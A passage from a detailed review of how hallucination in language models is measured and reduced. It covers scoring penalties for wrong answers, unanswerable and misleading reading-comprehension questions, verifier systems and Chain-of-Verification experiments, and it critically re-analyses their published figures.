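For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives this as 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.) The expected score from answering is then 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points at 80% confidence and 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points at 70%, so a model should decline to answer in the second case. A threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. Ordinary accuracy corresponds to a threshold of 0, and the AA-Omniscience net score, which has a penalty of 1, corresponds to a threshold of 0.5.

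Kalai and colleagues add two conditions. The question should state the threshold so that a model can adjust to it, and established tests such as SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, should include the penalties, not only special hallucination tests. AA-Omniscience meets neither condition fully. Its instructions encourage declining but don't specify how sure a model should be, so two models with the same knowledge can get different net scores because one is more cautious. The size of the penalty also greatly affects the score. With a penalty of 9, Fable 5.2's record of about 79 right and 12 wrong gives a score of −29, while a model that declined every question would score 0. Fable 5.2 might well have declined more often if the question had stated that penalty.

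Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, which varies with the question and the user, and that any practical choice will be somewhat arbitrary. Jackson and colleagues worry that even a penalty of 1 is too harsh. Only three of the 36 models at launch scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could use a penalty of 0.5, which by the formula above would make answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right exceeded one in three.

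Penalizing wrong answers also doesn't guarantee that a model raises its score by declining the right questions. With a penalty of 3, the unchecked run of 100 questions scores 60 − 75 = −15, and the check that discards a fifth of the answers at random raises the score to 48 − 60 = −12. Only 70.6% of the original answers were right, which is below the 75% needed to break even at this penalty, so removing any representative sample of them raises the score.

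A more basic difficulty is that a model needs an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right. If it assigns 95% probability to a false birthday, a penalty of 3 will not stop it from answering. A model that answered only when it was more likely to be right than wrong should score above zero on AA-Omniscience, yet 33 of the 36 launch models did not, even though they were instructed to admit ignorance. Either their estimates were wrong or they answered despite low estimates.

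Artificial Analysis argues in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article that launched the benchmark, that models should never make up facts, but that attempts which might fail are useful in other work, such as coding. A programmer can test a suggested fix and discard it if it fails, so adding a strong penalty for failed attempts to coding benchmarks might discourage useful ones.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and declined is also crude. It treats small and large errors alike, and it doesn't suit a response such as "sometime in autumn", which is less specific than a date but may be the most specific answer the model can give accurately. AA-Omniscience's partial grade handles some of these cases.

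Kalai and colleagues show that guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong scoring, but they did not train models under different scoring rules and compare them, so their argument doesn't establish how much of the hallucination in current models comes from that scoring. The gap between Haiku's 26% and GPT-5's 81% suggests that developers' other choices also matter a lot, since both companies faced much the same public benchmarks.

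### Cited claims over several turns: HalluHard

AA-Omniscience tests one short answer at a time, but people often ask for explanations and then follow up. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured hallucination in these longer conversations. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After the model answers, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, for three turns in all. Each question instructs the model to cite sources for its factual claims.

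For the three domains other than coding, a grading system takes up to five claims from each response, searches for the cited source, and reads its full text where possible. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the source does not exist or does not support the claim. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the statement that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but its designers chose questions whose answers should not change over time. The hallucination rate is

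hallucinated claims / claims that the system could check.

Unlike the AA-Omniscience rate, this rate includes correct claims in its denominator and excludes refusals. It also counts a true claim with the wrong citation as a hallucination, so it measures unsupported statements as well as false ones. For coding, the rate is instead the share of responses that contain at least one invented package, function or similar item. The averages in the table therefore combine per-claim and per-response rates.

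| Domain | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking, with web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

These were leading models when Fan and colleagues published the results in February 2026, but stronger ones have since replaced them. Web search roughly halved Opus 4.5's average, though it didn't help with coding. Search was much better at preventing invented sources than unsupported details. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share with content the source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Unsupported content remained common partly because the models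 could not open PDF files from the links they found.

The grader is fairly accurate, but not precise enough to settle small differences. Two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten responses, all on research questions. The grader agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content judgements.

In the three domains with citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, and found that 3–20% of the incorrect references in the first turn reappeared later. This suggests that self-correction may work poorly when the first answer stays in the context. In coding, the rate fell over the conversation, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

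More reasoning helped less consistently. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, while Opus 4.5's was about 45% at every setting. Models that reason more also tend to write longer answers with more claims, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and others invented. Models declined to answer more often when the item was invented and hallucinated more when it was real. Fan and colleagues suspect that invented titles are absent from the training data, whereas obscure real ones appear just enough to prompt a guess. A benchmark built only from invented items would therefore overstate how well models recognize what they don't know.

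## Reading comprehension: passages that do not contain the answer

Closed-book benchmarks test a model's recall, whereas reading-comprehension tests give it a passage to answer from. An answer can therefore be unfaithful to the passage as well as false. The risk is greatest when the passage doesn't contain the answer. The model should then decline to answer, but it may pick out a phrase that looks like an answer or supply one from memory.

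### Questions written to look answerable

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) began in 2016 with about 100,000 questions on paragraphs from Wikipedia. Every answer was a phrase in the paragraph, so a system could do well by choosing the phrase that best fitted the question, without checking that the text supported that answer. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) created SQuAD 2.0 by adding 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer. Crowdworkers wrote these questions, each of which had to concern things mentioned in the paragraph and have a plausible wrong answer there.

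One paragraph about laws protecting animals mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and a 1937 treaty that banned the hunting of right and gray whales. A reader could use it to answer "Which whales did the 1937 treaty protect?", but a crowdworker instead asked for the treaty's name, which the paragraph doesn't give. "Bald Eagle Protection Act" appears near the mention of the treaty and looks like a plausible answer.

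When systems answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the decoy that the crowdworker had marked, and people's mistakes followed much the same pattern. Rajpurkar and colleagues also inspected 100 of the unanswerable questions. In 21, the writer had swapped a name, number or date, for example by asking about a fourth report when the passage described the third. Another 20 used an antonym, and in 24 the passage didn't contain the information. Seven were actually answerable, so even a perfect reader would lose a few points.

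### What exact match and F1 can see

SQuAD has two scores, both of which ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match gives 1 point if the answer is identical to a stored answer and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the stored answer).

F1 resembles ROUGE-L but ignores word order. *SQuAD* (2016), the paper that introduced the dataset, gives an example in which two people answered "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Scored against each other, these answers get 0 on exact match and 0.67 on F1. When a question has several stored answers, the score is from the best match.

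Declining to answer scores 1 on an unanswerable question, where any answer scores 0, and declining scores 0 on an answerable question. A system that declined every question would score 48.9% on the test set, because 4,332 of the 8,862 questions are unanswerable. The best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tried had an F1 of 66.3%, compared with 89.5% for people. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), systems overtook people in March 2019 and reached 93.01% in 2020.

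These rules discourage constant guessing, but they treat a wrong answer and a needless refusal alike. Suppose a system thinks a question is answerable with probability p, and that its answers to answerable questions average an F1 of q. Answering has an expected score of pq and declining has an expected score of 1 − p, so it should answer whenever

p > 1/(1 + q).

For q = 0.9, the threshold is about 53%. A system tuned for F1 will therefore answer many questions that it scores as quite likely to be unanswerable.

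F1 also distinguishes poorly between different kinds of unfaithful answers. The table shows three failures on the animal-protection paragraph, with invented answers.

| Failure | Question and stored answer | Model's answer | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the passage | How much opposition did the later laws meet? "Little opposition" | "Strong opposition" | 0.50 |
| Adds what the passage does not say | Which whales did the treaty protect? "Right and gray whales" | "Right, gray and blue whales" | 0.89 |
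| Gives a true answer from memory | What was the treaty called? No answer | "International Agreement for the Regulation of Whaling" | 0 |

The contradictory answer scores 0.5 because one of its two words is right. Adding the invented blue whales lowers F1 by 0.11, as a harmless extra word would. The treaty's real name scores 0, as the Bald Eagle Protection Act would, so F1 marks the answer as a failure whether or not it is true. On answerable questions, F1 can't detect the use of memory, since a model that recalls "right and gray whales" without reading the paragraph scores 1. The Chain-of-Verification experiments rely on this overlap between what models remember and what passages contain by using MultiSpanQA, a reading-comprehension set, without its passages.

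### Counting and arithmetic over a passage

An answer copied from the passage can also be wrong. *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of 96,567 questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph, often from a history article or a report of an American football game. Crowdworkers could submit a question only if an existing system, BiDAF, got it wrong.

In one passage, Matt Prater kicks a 43-yard field goal and John Kasay kicks field goals of 39, 44 and 42 yards. When asked who kicked the most, BiDAF answered Prater instead of Kasay. In another, a movement has 60,000 adherents before a later event reduces them by 75%. When asked how many were left, BiDAF answered 60,000 instead of 15,000. When asked how much more than its $12 million estimate a painting had fetched, it gave the full price of $16.3 million instead of the $4.3 million difference.

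All three wrong answers appear in their passages, while two of the right ones, 15,000 and $4.3 million, do not. A check that only looked for the answer in the text would therefore accept the three wrong answers and reject these two correct ones. A model has to redo the arithmetic to verify answers like these two.

Dua and colleagues changed F1 for these questions so that the score is 0 if the numbers in the two answers differ, whatever other words the answers share. The earlier example of "23 episodes" against "24 episodes" now scores 0 instead of 0.5.

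The stored answers are also sometimes imprecise. One passage says that James Douglas married before 1543 and inherited a title in 1553. The stored answer to how many years separated the two events is 10, but the passage supports only "more than 10". A model that pointed this out could lose marks.

The best existing system scored 32.7% when DROP appeared, and expert humans scored 96.4%. Later models narrowed the gap. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, report an F1 of 84.3% for OpenAI's o3-mini, since superseded, on a set of DROP questions. When people made small edits, such as reversing the order of two events or changing "shortest" to "longest", the model got every version right in only 53.5% of the sets of versions. Some decline is expected, because a model that is right 84% of the time would get two independent questions both right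 only about 71% of the time. The rest suggests that some correct answers did not come from reliable reading.

### Missing and misleading passages

Many AI products search for documents and have a model answer from the results, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search may return nothing useful, or it may return a passage that is wrong. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested both cases on three small open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each question came with five passages, in four conditions:

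- **Supportive:** all five come from the passages that support the answer, with repeats where there are too few.
- **Degraded:** three support the answer, and two are on the topic but lack it.
- **Missing:** all five are on the topic but lack the answer.
- **Misleading:** one supporting passage now gives a wrong answer, and the other four lack the answer.

For example, one passage named Tami Lynn as the singer of a song, and the misleading version replaced her name with Anne Archer's. The study used 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions, which contains real Google queries, and half from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. A clean replacement was possible for 532 of the 1,000 questions.

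The model should answer in the first two conditions and abstain in the last two. Setiawan used two main measures:

answer rate when it should abstain = questions answered / all questions in the missing or misleading condition

false abstention cost = questions declined / questions the model is able to answer.

The second denominator contains the questions that a model answered correctly from supportive passages when told to abstain if the context was insufficient. This avoids penalizing a model for declining questions it couldn't have answered anyway.

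The table compares five procedures on the same test, with results averaged over the three models and two question sets. The first three are single prompts. The other two add a second pass in which the model answers from memory, without any passages. The fourth abstains if the model's two answers conflict. The fifth uses a separate entailment model to check whether any passage contradicts the answer from memory, and abstains if one does. Both keep the first result when the model has no confident answer from memory.

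| Procedure | Answered, missing | Answered, misleading | False abstention, supportive | False abstention, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the context only | 6.2% | 58.2% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Also told to abstain if the context is insufficient | 0.3% | 41.6% | 0% | 8.7% |
| Also told to reason about sufficiency first | 0% | 37.8% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| Compare with the model's answer from memory | 0.1% | 13.3% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
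| Check passages against memory with an entailment model | 0.2% | 14.0% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

The 0% for supportive passages in the second row follows from the definition, so it does not reflect the correct answers that were lost. In the supportive condition, adding the instruction to abstain turned 378 answers into refusals, and 173 of those answers had been correct.

The instruction nearly eliminated answers when the passage did not contain one. This is encouraging, but these questions are probably much easier to decline than those in SQuAD 2.0, whose writers tried to mislead. Rajpurkar and colleagues also made unanswerable examples automatically by pairing questions with other paragraphs from the same article. Their best system had an F1 of 83.0% on a dataset that included those examples and 67.6% on SQuAD 2.0.

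Misleading passages were far more damaging. Even with the instruction to abstain, the models answered 41.6% of these questions. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct. Setiawan counts even the correct answers as failures here because the benchmark tests whether a model detects unreliable context.

It's debatable whether repeating the planted error is a failure of reading. The models were told to use only the context, which named Anne Archer as the song's singer, so the answer is false but faithful to the passage. Even a model that carefully checked the answer against the passage would find support for it.

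Rereading could still catch a clumsy edit. In one altered passage about football coaches, Linda Warren's name replaced Don Shula's, but the next sentence still mentioned Shula. Models also answered fewer misleading questions from HotpotQA than from Google queries, perhaps because changing one fact broke its connection with another. With the instruction to abstain, they answered 14–28% of the misleading HotpotQA questions and 43–74% of the misleading Google queries.

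Comparing the answer with memory does bring in different information, but these models' memories were poor, and without passages they correctly answered only 12% of the questions used in the misleading condition. Relative to the plain instruction to abstain, the comparison removed about 68% of the answers to misleading questions, but also half of the correct answers from supportive passages. The entailment check removed about 66% of the answers to misleading questions and 31% of the correct answers. Both methods did better than discarding answers at random, but few users would accept losing so many correct answers, and Setiawan presents them as diagnostic tools, not remedies.

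For the Google queries only, Setiawan also tested the entailment model with the stored correct answer in place of Llama-3.1-8B's answer from memory. False abstention with supportive passages fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, so most of it had come from wrong answers from memory. The answer rate for misleading questions barely changed, from 7.4% to 6.9%. With degraded passages, false abstention was still 58.3%, so the entailment model was apparently also treating irrelevant passages as contradictions.

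The study has limits. The models were small and compressed to run on a home graphics card, and larger ones may store enough facts to detect more planted errors. No other passage contradicted the false one, whereas a real search might return one that does. In a sample of 200 edits, 13% produced a passage that made little sense, although excluding these made the models' results slightly worse.

### Read, then verify

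Researchers built systems with a separate checking step soon after SQuAD 2.0 appeared. *Read + Verify* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2018) splits the task between two neural networks. The reader estimates the probability that the question has no answer, and picks a candidate answer even when that probability is high. The verifier then compares the question and candidate with the sentence the candidate came from, and makes its own estimate of the probability. The system averages the two estimates and declines to answer if the average exceeds a threshold.

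Suppose the question is whose extinction led to the decline of rainforests, but according to the passage, the extinction of the dinosaurs let rainforests spread. A reader may propose "dinosaurs" because most of the words match. A verifier that looks only at the relevant sentence is more likely to notice that "decline" and "spread" conflict.

The verifier raised F1 on the development questions from 69.1% to 71.5% with the weaker reader and from 73.7% to 74.8% with the stronger one. But Hu and colleagues' breakdown for the weaker reader shows that the system gave more wrong answers with the verifier than without it.

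| Outcome, as a share of all questions | Reader alone | With verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 27.0% | 30.3% |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | 5.9% | 8.4% |
| Answerable, declined | 17.0% | 11.3% |
| Unanswerable, declined | 39.9% | 38.2% |
| Unanswerable, answered | 10.2% | 11.8% |
| **Wrong-answer rate** | 16.1% | 20.2% |
| **Coverage** | 43.1% | 50.5% |

The gain came from answering questions that the reader alone had needlessly declined. The error rate among answers also rose, from about 37% to 40%. With the stronger reader, the wrong-answer rate rose from 15.4% to 16.8%.

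The verifier still helped at stricter thresholds, where the stronger reader was more precise with it than without it. Hu and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1, which doesn't penalize a wrong answer more than a needless refusal. The same system could have made fewer mistakes at a stricter setting. The verifier was also better at catching contradictions than omissions. Of 50 unanswerable questions that the full system got wrong, 23 asked about something the passage didn't say or a condition that nothing in it met, while four involved an opposite and none involved a simple negation.

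*Retrospective Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zhang, Yang and Zhao, 2020) divides the work differently. One module reads the passage and question and scores only whether the passage contains an answer. A second looks for the answer and also scores whether there is one, and the system combines the two scores. In one example, the passage ranked Southern California third among American urban regions, after the Great Lakes and the Northeast. When asked which regions came second and third after Southern California, the ordinary system named those two, while the new one gave no answer.

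By then the underlying language models were much better, and verification added less. It raised test F1 from 90.9% to 91.4% with the ALBERT model and from 91.4% to 92.1% with ELECTRA. Part of the gain came from using two networks. On the development questions, ALBERT alone had an exact-match score of 87.0%, two ordinary copies together had 87.6%, and the system with verification had 87.8%, which is about 24 more questions out of 11,873 than the two copies.

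It's also unclear whether this system answered fewer unanswerable questions. In one of Zhang and colleagues' breakdowns for ALBERT, the share it answered fell from 8.6% to 7.6%. In another, the baseline is 6.6%, so the share would have risen. With ELECTRA, the share fell from 7.4% to 6.5%.

These checkers were separate networks or modules trained on about 43,000 labelled examples of unanswerable questions, so they did not perform self-verification as the term applies to a chatbot. A chatbot asked to reread a passage has only its general training, and it already had the passage when it first answered.

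Few recent studies seem to test whether a general-purpose model can re-check its answer against a passage, apart from work on correcting news summaries, discussed later. The closest is the 2026 study of 29 open models from the first section. In that study, revision lowered average accuracy on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions about passages under all five wordings. But BoolQ's questions all have answers, so the experiment can't show whether re-checking would help a model decline to answer when the passage doesn't contain the answer. Nguyen and colleagues' highlighting prompt lowered their consistency-based hallucination score on part of DROP from 8.6% to 4.9%, but the model marks facts before answering instead of checking its answer afterwards.

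The gains from 2018 to 2020 may therefore not carry over to a model merely told to check itself. A fair test would keep the first answers fixed, use questions as deceptive as those in SQuAD 2.0, and count both the unsupported answers the check removes and the correct ones it loses. It should also compare the check with a one-sentence instruction to decline when the passage is insufficient, because in Setiawan's experiment that instruction cut answers to questions with missing evidence from 6.2% to 0.3% without a second pass.

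## Chain-of-Verification on lists, short answers and biographies

A model answering closed-book questions has no passage to reread, so a useful check has to help it recall something its first attempt missed. In Chain-of-Verification, an early method for this, the model turns its draft answer into small factual questions and answers them one by one. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on lists, short answers and biographies. In every test, it increased the share of the model's statements that were correct.

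### Four steps, and what the model sees in the third

Their main example asks for politicians born in New York City.

1. **Draft.** The model answers as usual. ChatGPT's list included Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. **Plan.** The model reads the draft and writes questions that test it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. **Check.** It answers those questions: Chicago for Clinton, Queens (part of New York City) for Trump, and Boston for Bloomberg.
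4. **Revise.** With the draft and the new answers in view, it writes a final list, which keeps Trump and drops the other two.

The same model carries out every step without a search engine, so the whole procedure is self-correction. Its variants differ mainly in the third step:

- **Joint:** one prompt produces both the questions and their answers, with the draft in view.
- **Two-step:** a separate prompt contains all the questions but not the draft.
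- **Factored:** each question gets its own prompt, so the model sees neither the draft nor its other answers.
- **Factor-and-revise:** after the factored step, another prompt compares each answer with the matching claim in the draft and labels the claim consistent, partly consistent or inconsistent.

Hiding the draft matters because a language model continues the text in front of it. If that text lists Clinton among politicians born in New York, the model is more likely to answer "New York" when asked where she was born, repeating the error. For the same reason, *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* adopts the factored variant for reasoning problems. In the 2023 experiments, the factored variant beat the joint one on all four tests, though sometimes only slightly.

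The draft still influences the check because it determines which questions the model generates. For example, checking someone's birthplace won't reveal that the person was never a politician.

The cross-check in factor-and-revise can also go wrong. Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate the cross-check with a draft that mentions the US annexation of Texas in 1845 and a checking answer that Texas seceded from Mexico in 1836. They say the model should detect an inconsistency, but both dates are right because they belong to different events. A model that followed this example would discard a true statement.

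### Shorter lists with fewer wrong names

The experiments used Llama 65B, an open model Meta released in early 2023. For the first test, Dhuliawala and colleagues generated 56 questions of the form "Who are some [profession]s who were born in [city]?" and scored the answers against Wikidata, a public database that typically held about 600 correct names per question. The second test had 55 questions made from Wikipedia category names, such as "Name some endemic orchids of Vietnam". Precision is the share of listed names that are correct, with the names from all questions pooled.

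| Llama 65B | Wikidata precision | Right names per answer | Wrong names per answer | Category-list precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.59 | 2.95 | 0.12 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.22 |

On the Wikidata questions, the two-step variant reduced the number of wrong names by 77%. It also reduced the number of correct names by 36%, which Dhuliawala and colleagues call "relatively small". The answers that remained had an average of 0.38 correct names and 0.68 wrong ones. This is clearly better than chance, since deleting the same number of names at random would have left 0.18 correct and 0.88 wrong.

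The totals are less impressive. Across all 56 questions, the drafts contained 33 right names and 165 wrong ones, and the final lists contained 21 right and 38 wrong. At least 35 of the 56 final lists therefore had no right name. The average list shrank from between three and four names to about one, and nearly two thirds of the remaining names were wrong, so a user who asked for "some politicians" might find the final list of little use.

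It's harder to tell how many correct names the check removed from the category lists, because the published counts don't match the published precision. For the two-step variant, Dhuliawala and colleagues report 0.50 correct names and 0.52 wrong ones per answer, which would give a precision of 0.49, not the published 0.21. The factored variant's counts, 0.52 and 1.52, would give 0.25, not the published 0.22.

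The answer key may also be unreliable. The category questions come from QUEST, a dataset built from Wikipedia categories. Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025) rechecked the answers to 100 QUEST questions by hand in *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*. They estimate that a third or more of the apparent errors in an earlier experiment came from incorrect or debatable answers in the dataset. If the 55 category questions have the same problem, some of the names counted as hallucinations were probably right.

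### 70% of questions and 17% of names

Dhuliawala and colleagues explain the gain on Wikidata by noting that only about 17% of the names in the draft lists were right, but when the model got a separate question about each name, it answered about 70% of them correctly.

These figures measure different tasks. To write the list, the model has to find names that fit a city and a profession, whereas to answer a checking question it has to recall one fact about a named person. A model may correctly answer that Clinton was born in Chicago and still list her under New York, which she represented in the Senate. The 70% is the accuracy of the checking answers, not of the names in the final list.

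If a draft has 100 names, 17 right and 83 wrong, and the model gives the correct birthplace for 70% of each group, it keeps about 12 of the right names and removes about 58 of the wrong ones. It gives a false birthplace for the other 25 wrong names. If that birthplace is always the city in the question, all 25 stay and precision is 12/37, or 32%. If it is always some other city, all 25 are removed and precision is 100%.

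The two-step variant actually left about 11 right names and 19 wrong ones per hundred draft names, which is much closer to the first case. The model therefore seems to have often repeated its drafting errors when checking, as one might expect when both steps rely on the same memory. Other faults could have contributed, such as the inclusion of people with the wrong profession or a final step that ignored the checking answers.

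### Why yes/no questions did worse

Checking questions can be open ("Where was he born?") or yes/no questions that restate the draft's claim ("Was he born in Boston?"). On the category lists, the factored variant had a precision of 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. Precision was 0.16 when the questions came from a fixed template and asked whether each name answered the original question.

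Examples from ChatGPT suggest that yes/no questions undo part of the benefit of hiding the draft, because they show the model the draft's claim again. ChatGPT correctly gave Fumio Kishida's birth date as 29 July 1957, but said yes when asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957. It also correctly gave Washington, D.C. as the birthplace of John F. Kennedy Jr., but when a question suggested Boston, it agreed and then named the Washington hospital where he was born.

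In the joint variant, where the draft is in the model's context anyway, open and yes/no questions both gave a score of 0.15. That fits the explanation, but the evidence is weak. If the lists were of similar length, the gap between 0.19 and 0.22 is about four names across the test.

### Short answers: MultiSpanQA without its passages

MultiSpanQA is a reading-comprehension dataset whose questions have several answers in different parts of a passage. Dhuliawala and colleagues withheld the passages and used 418 questions with short factual answers, so their test measured memory rather than reading. One question asks who invented the first printing press and in what year, and the dataset's answers are Johannes Gutenberg and 1450.

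This test also measured recall, the share of stored answers that the model gave. F1 can also be written in terms of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Llama 65B | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Joint | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Factored | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The rise in recall is the study's best evidence that the method can recover facts as well as remove errors. The revised answers matched about 8 more of every 100 stored answers than the drafts did. Deleting answers can't raise recall, so the revisions must have matched some stored answers that the drafts missed. In some cases, the revision may only have reworded a correct answer so that it was closer to the stored one. Half of the model's answers were still wrong after the check.

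Dhuliawala and colleagues also conclude that training a model to follow instructions does not reduce hallucination, because Llama 2 70B Chat had an F1 score of only 0.20 here. But its recall of 0.40 was slightly higher than Llama 65B's drafts achieved, and its low F1 came from a precision of 0.13. It had no sample answers to imitate, while Llama 65B had three, so the comparison partly measures whether a model was shown the right format.

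### Biographies: fewer claims, and fewer false ones

The biography scores come from an automatic version of FActScore, which measures the percentage of statements that are supported. The table's last two columns are approximate because they are calculated by multiplying the average score by the average number of facts.

| Llama 65B | FActScore | Facts per biography | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
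| Draft only | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor-and-revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Factor-and-revise removed about half of the unsupported facts and only about 5% of the supported ones, a far better trade-off than on the Wikidata lists. The plain factored variant lost almost two supported facts per biography, so the explicit comparison in factor-and-revise seems to have helped the model keep true statements as well as drop false ones.

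Dhuliawala and colleagues emphasize that this score beat those of ChatGPT (58.7) and PerplexityAI (61.6), which searches the web. But ChatGPT's biographies were much longer, averaging 34.7 facts each. About 20 of those facts were supported, more than twice as many as in the checked Llama biographies. PerplexityAI also still did better on the rarest facts.

To test the effect of length, Dhuliawala and colleagues cut the long biographies written by Llama 2 70B Chat to ten sentences, which raised their score only from 41.3 to 42.7. Brevity alone therefore probably explains little of the 15.5-point gain, although cutting off the end of a text is not the same as leaving out its riskiest claims.

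The scores' dependence on the grader is a more serious worry. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, re-tested five ways of training models to be more factual and found that changing the evidence source or the grading model moved scores more than any of the five methods did. FActScore and similar metrics also give credit for supported claims that are irrelevant to the prompt. Excluding these claims lowered precision by 4–15 points for the methods that gave long answers. Chain-of-Verification was not among the five. Using the same grader before and after the check cancels some of the grader's bias, but a check that rewrites the text can also change the grader's errors.

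The study also has no baseline with equal computation, such as sampling many drafts and keeping the claims that recur. Factor-and-revise takes a lot of computation. If the model asks one question per fact, a biography with 17 facts needs about 34 extra prompts to answer the questions and cross-check the answers.

### Newer models

Few researchers seem to have repeated these tests on newer models. The closest replication comes from another group at Meta. *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares its own method with factor-and-revise on two sizes of Llama 3.1. It scores the answers with VeriScore, which checks individual claims against search results and reports F1 instead of precision alone.

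| Prompts | 70B, draft only | 70B, checked | 8B, draft only | 8B, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (concepts and objects) | 64.3 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 44.1 |
| Fava (mixed factual requests) | 52.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 38.7 |
| AlpacaFact (users' factual requests) | 63.8 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 51.3 |
| Biographies | 37.1 | 37.7 | 28.9 | 25.1 |

The check hardly changed the larger model's biography scores, slightly lowered its other scores, and made the smaller model much worse. Chen and colleagues report that the checked answers often had high precision but were shorter, so their recall was low. GPT-4o, used as a grader, rated the larger model's checked answers above its unchecked ones in only 31–39% of comparisons.

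The choice of metric accounts for much of this apparent failure to replicate. In Chen and colleagues' test, a biography needed 43 supported claims for full recall. Applying that standard to the 2023 averages gives an F1 of 31.1 for Llama 65B's drafts and 31.8 after factor-and-revise. The 15.5-point gain shrinks to less than one point, close to the 0.6 points that Chen and colleagues found with the 70B model. The comparison is rough because the two metrics extract claims differently. Still, the model may be behaving the same way in both tests, dropping many false claims and adding few true ones. A reader who mainly wants to avoid false statements would find that more useful than the small F1 gain suggests. The 8B results are harder to explain this way.

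Chen and colleagues also gave the model retrieved documents during the checking step, which makes the verification external. This raised the 70B model's LongFact score to 67.4, but supplying documents before the first draft raised it to 72.7. The ranking was the same on the other three sets of prompts.

Scales and colleagues found something similar with lists. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro answer QUEST questions from supplied documents, then check each candidate answer separately against the documents the model had cited for it. When a search had selected the documents, a better first prompt, which asked for evidence and reasoning with each candidate, raised F1 from 0.67 to 0.81. The check then raised it to 0.83. On 28 simpler questions, closer to those in the 2023 category test, the check changed F1 from 0.75 to 0.74. These question sets are too small to show whether differences of one or two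 points are real, but the larger gain came from improving the first answer.

A broader comparison gives no stronger evidence that Chain-of-Verification helps on factual questions. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports results averaged over several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with about 100 questions per dataset. On HotpotQA, Chain-of-Verification raised accuracy from 80.8% to 83.0%, while asking the models to reason step by step gave 83.3%.

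In *Enhancing Factual Accuracy and Citation Generation in LLMs via Multi-Stage Self-Verification*, García, Shi and Feng (2025) give a much larger improvement for a similar method, with hallucination falling from 25% to 12%. This result should be ignored because they describe their experimental results as "fabricated". The method also has the model produce plausible citations without looking anything up.

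All the models in these re-tests are now old, but newer ones still struggle with lists. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on 9,045 questions with three to ten answers each. Without extended reasoning, the best model had an F1 below 37%. Extended reasoning made every model that offered it more accurate, and supplying the relevant Wikipedia page helped greatly. The paper did not test Chain-of-Verification, but its results suggest a limit on how much the method could help, because the main difficulty was recalling the right entries, and a check that mostly deletes wrong entries does not add missing ones.

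## Self-correction on arithmetic, commonsense and multi-hop questions

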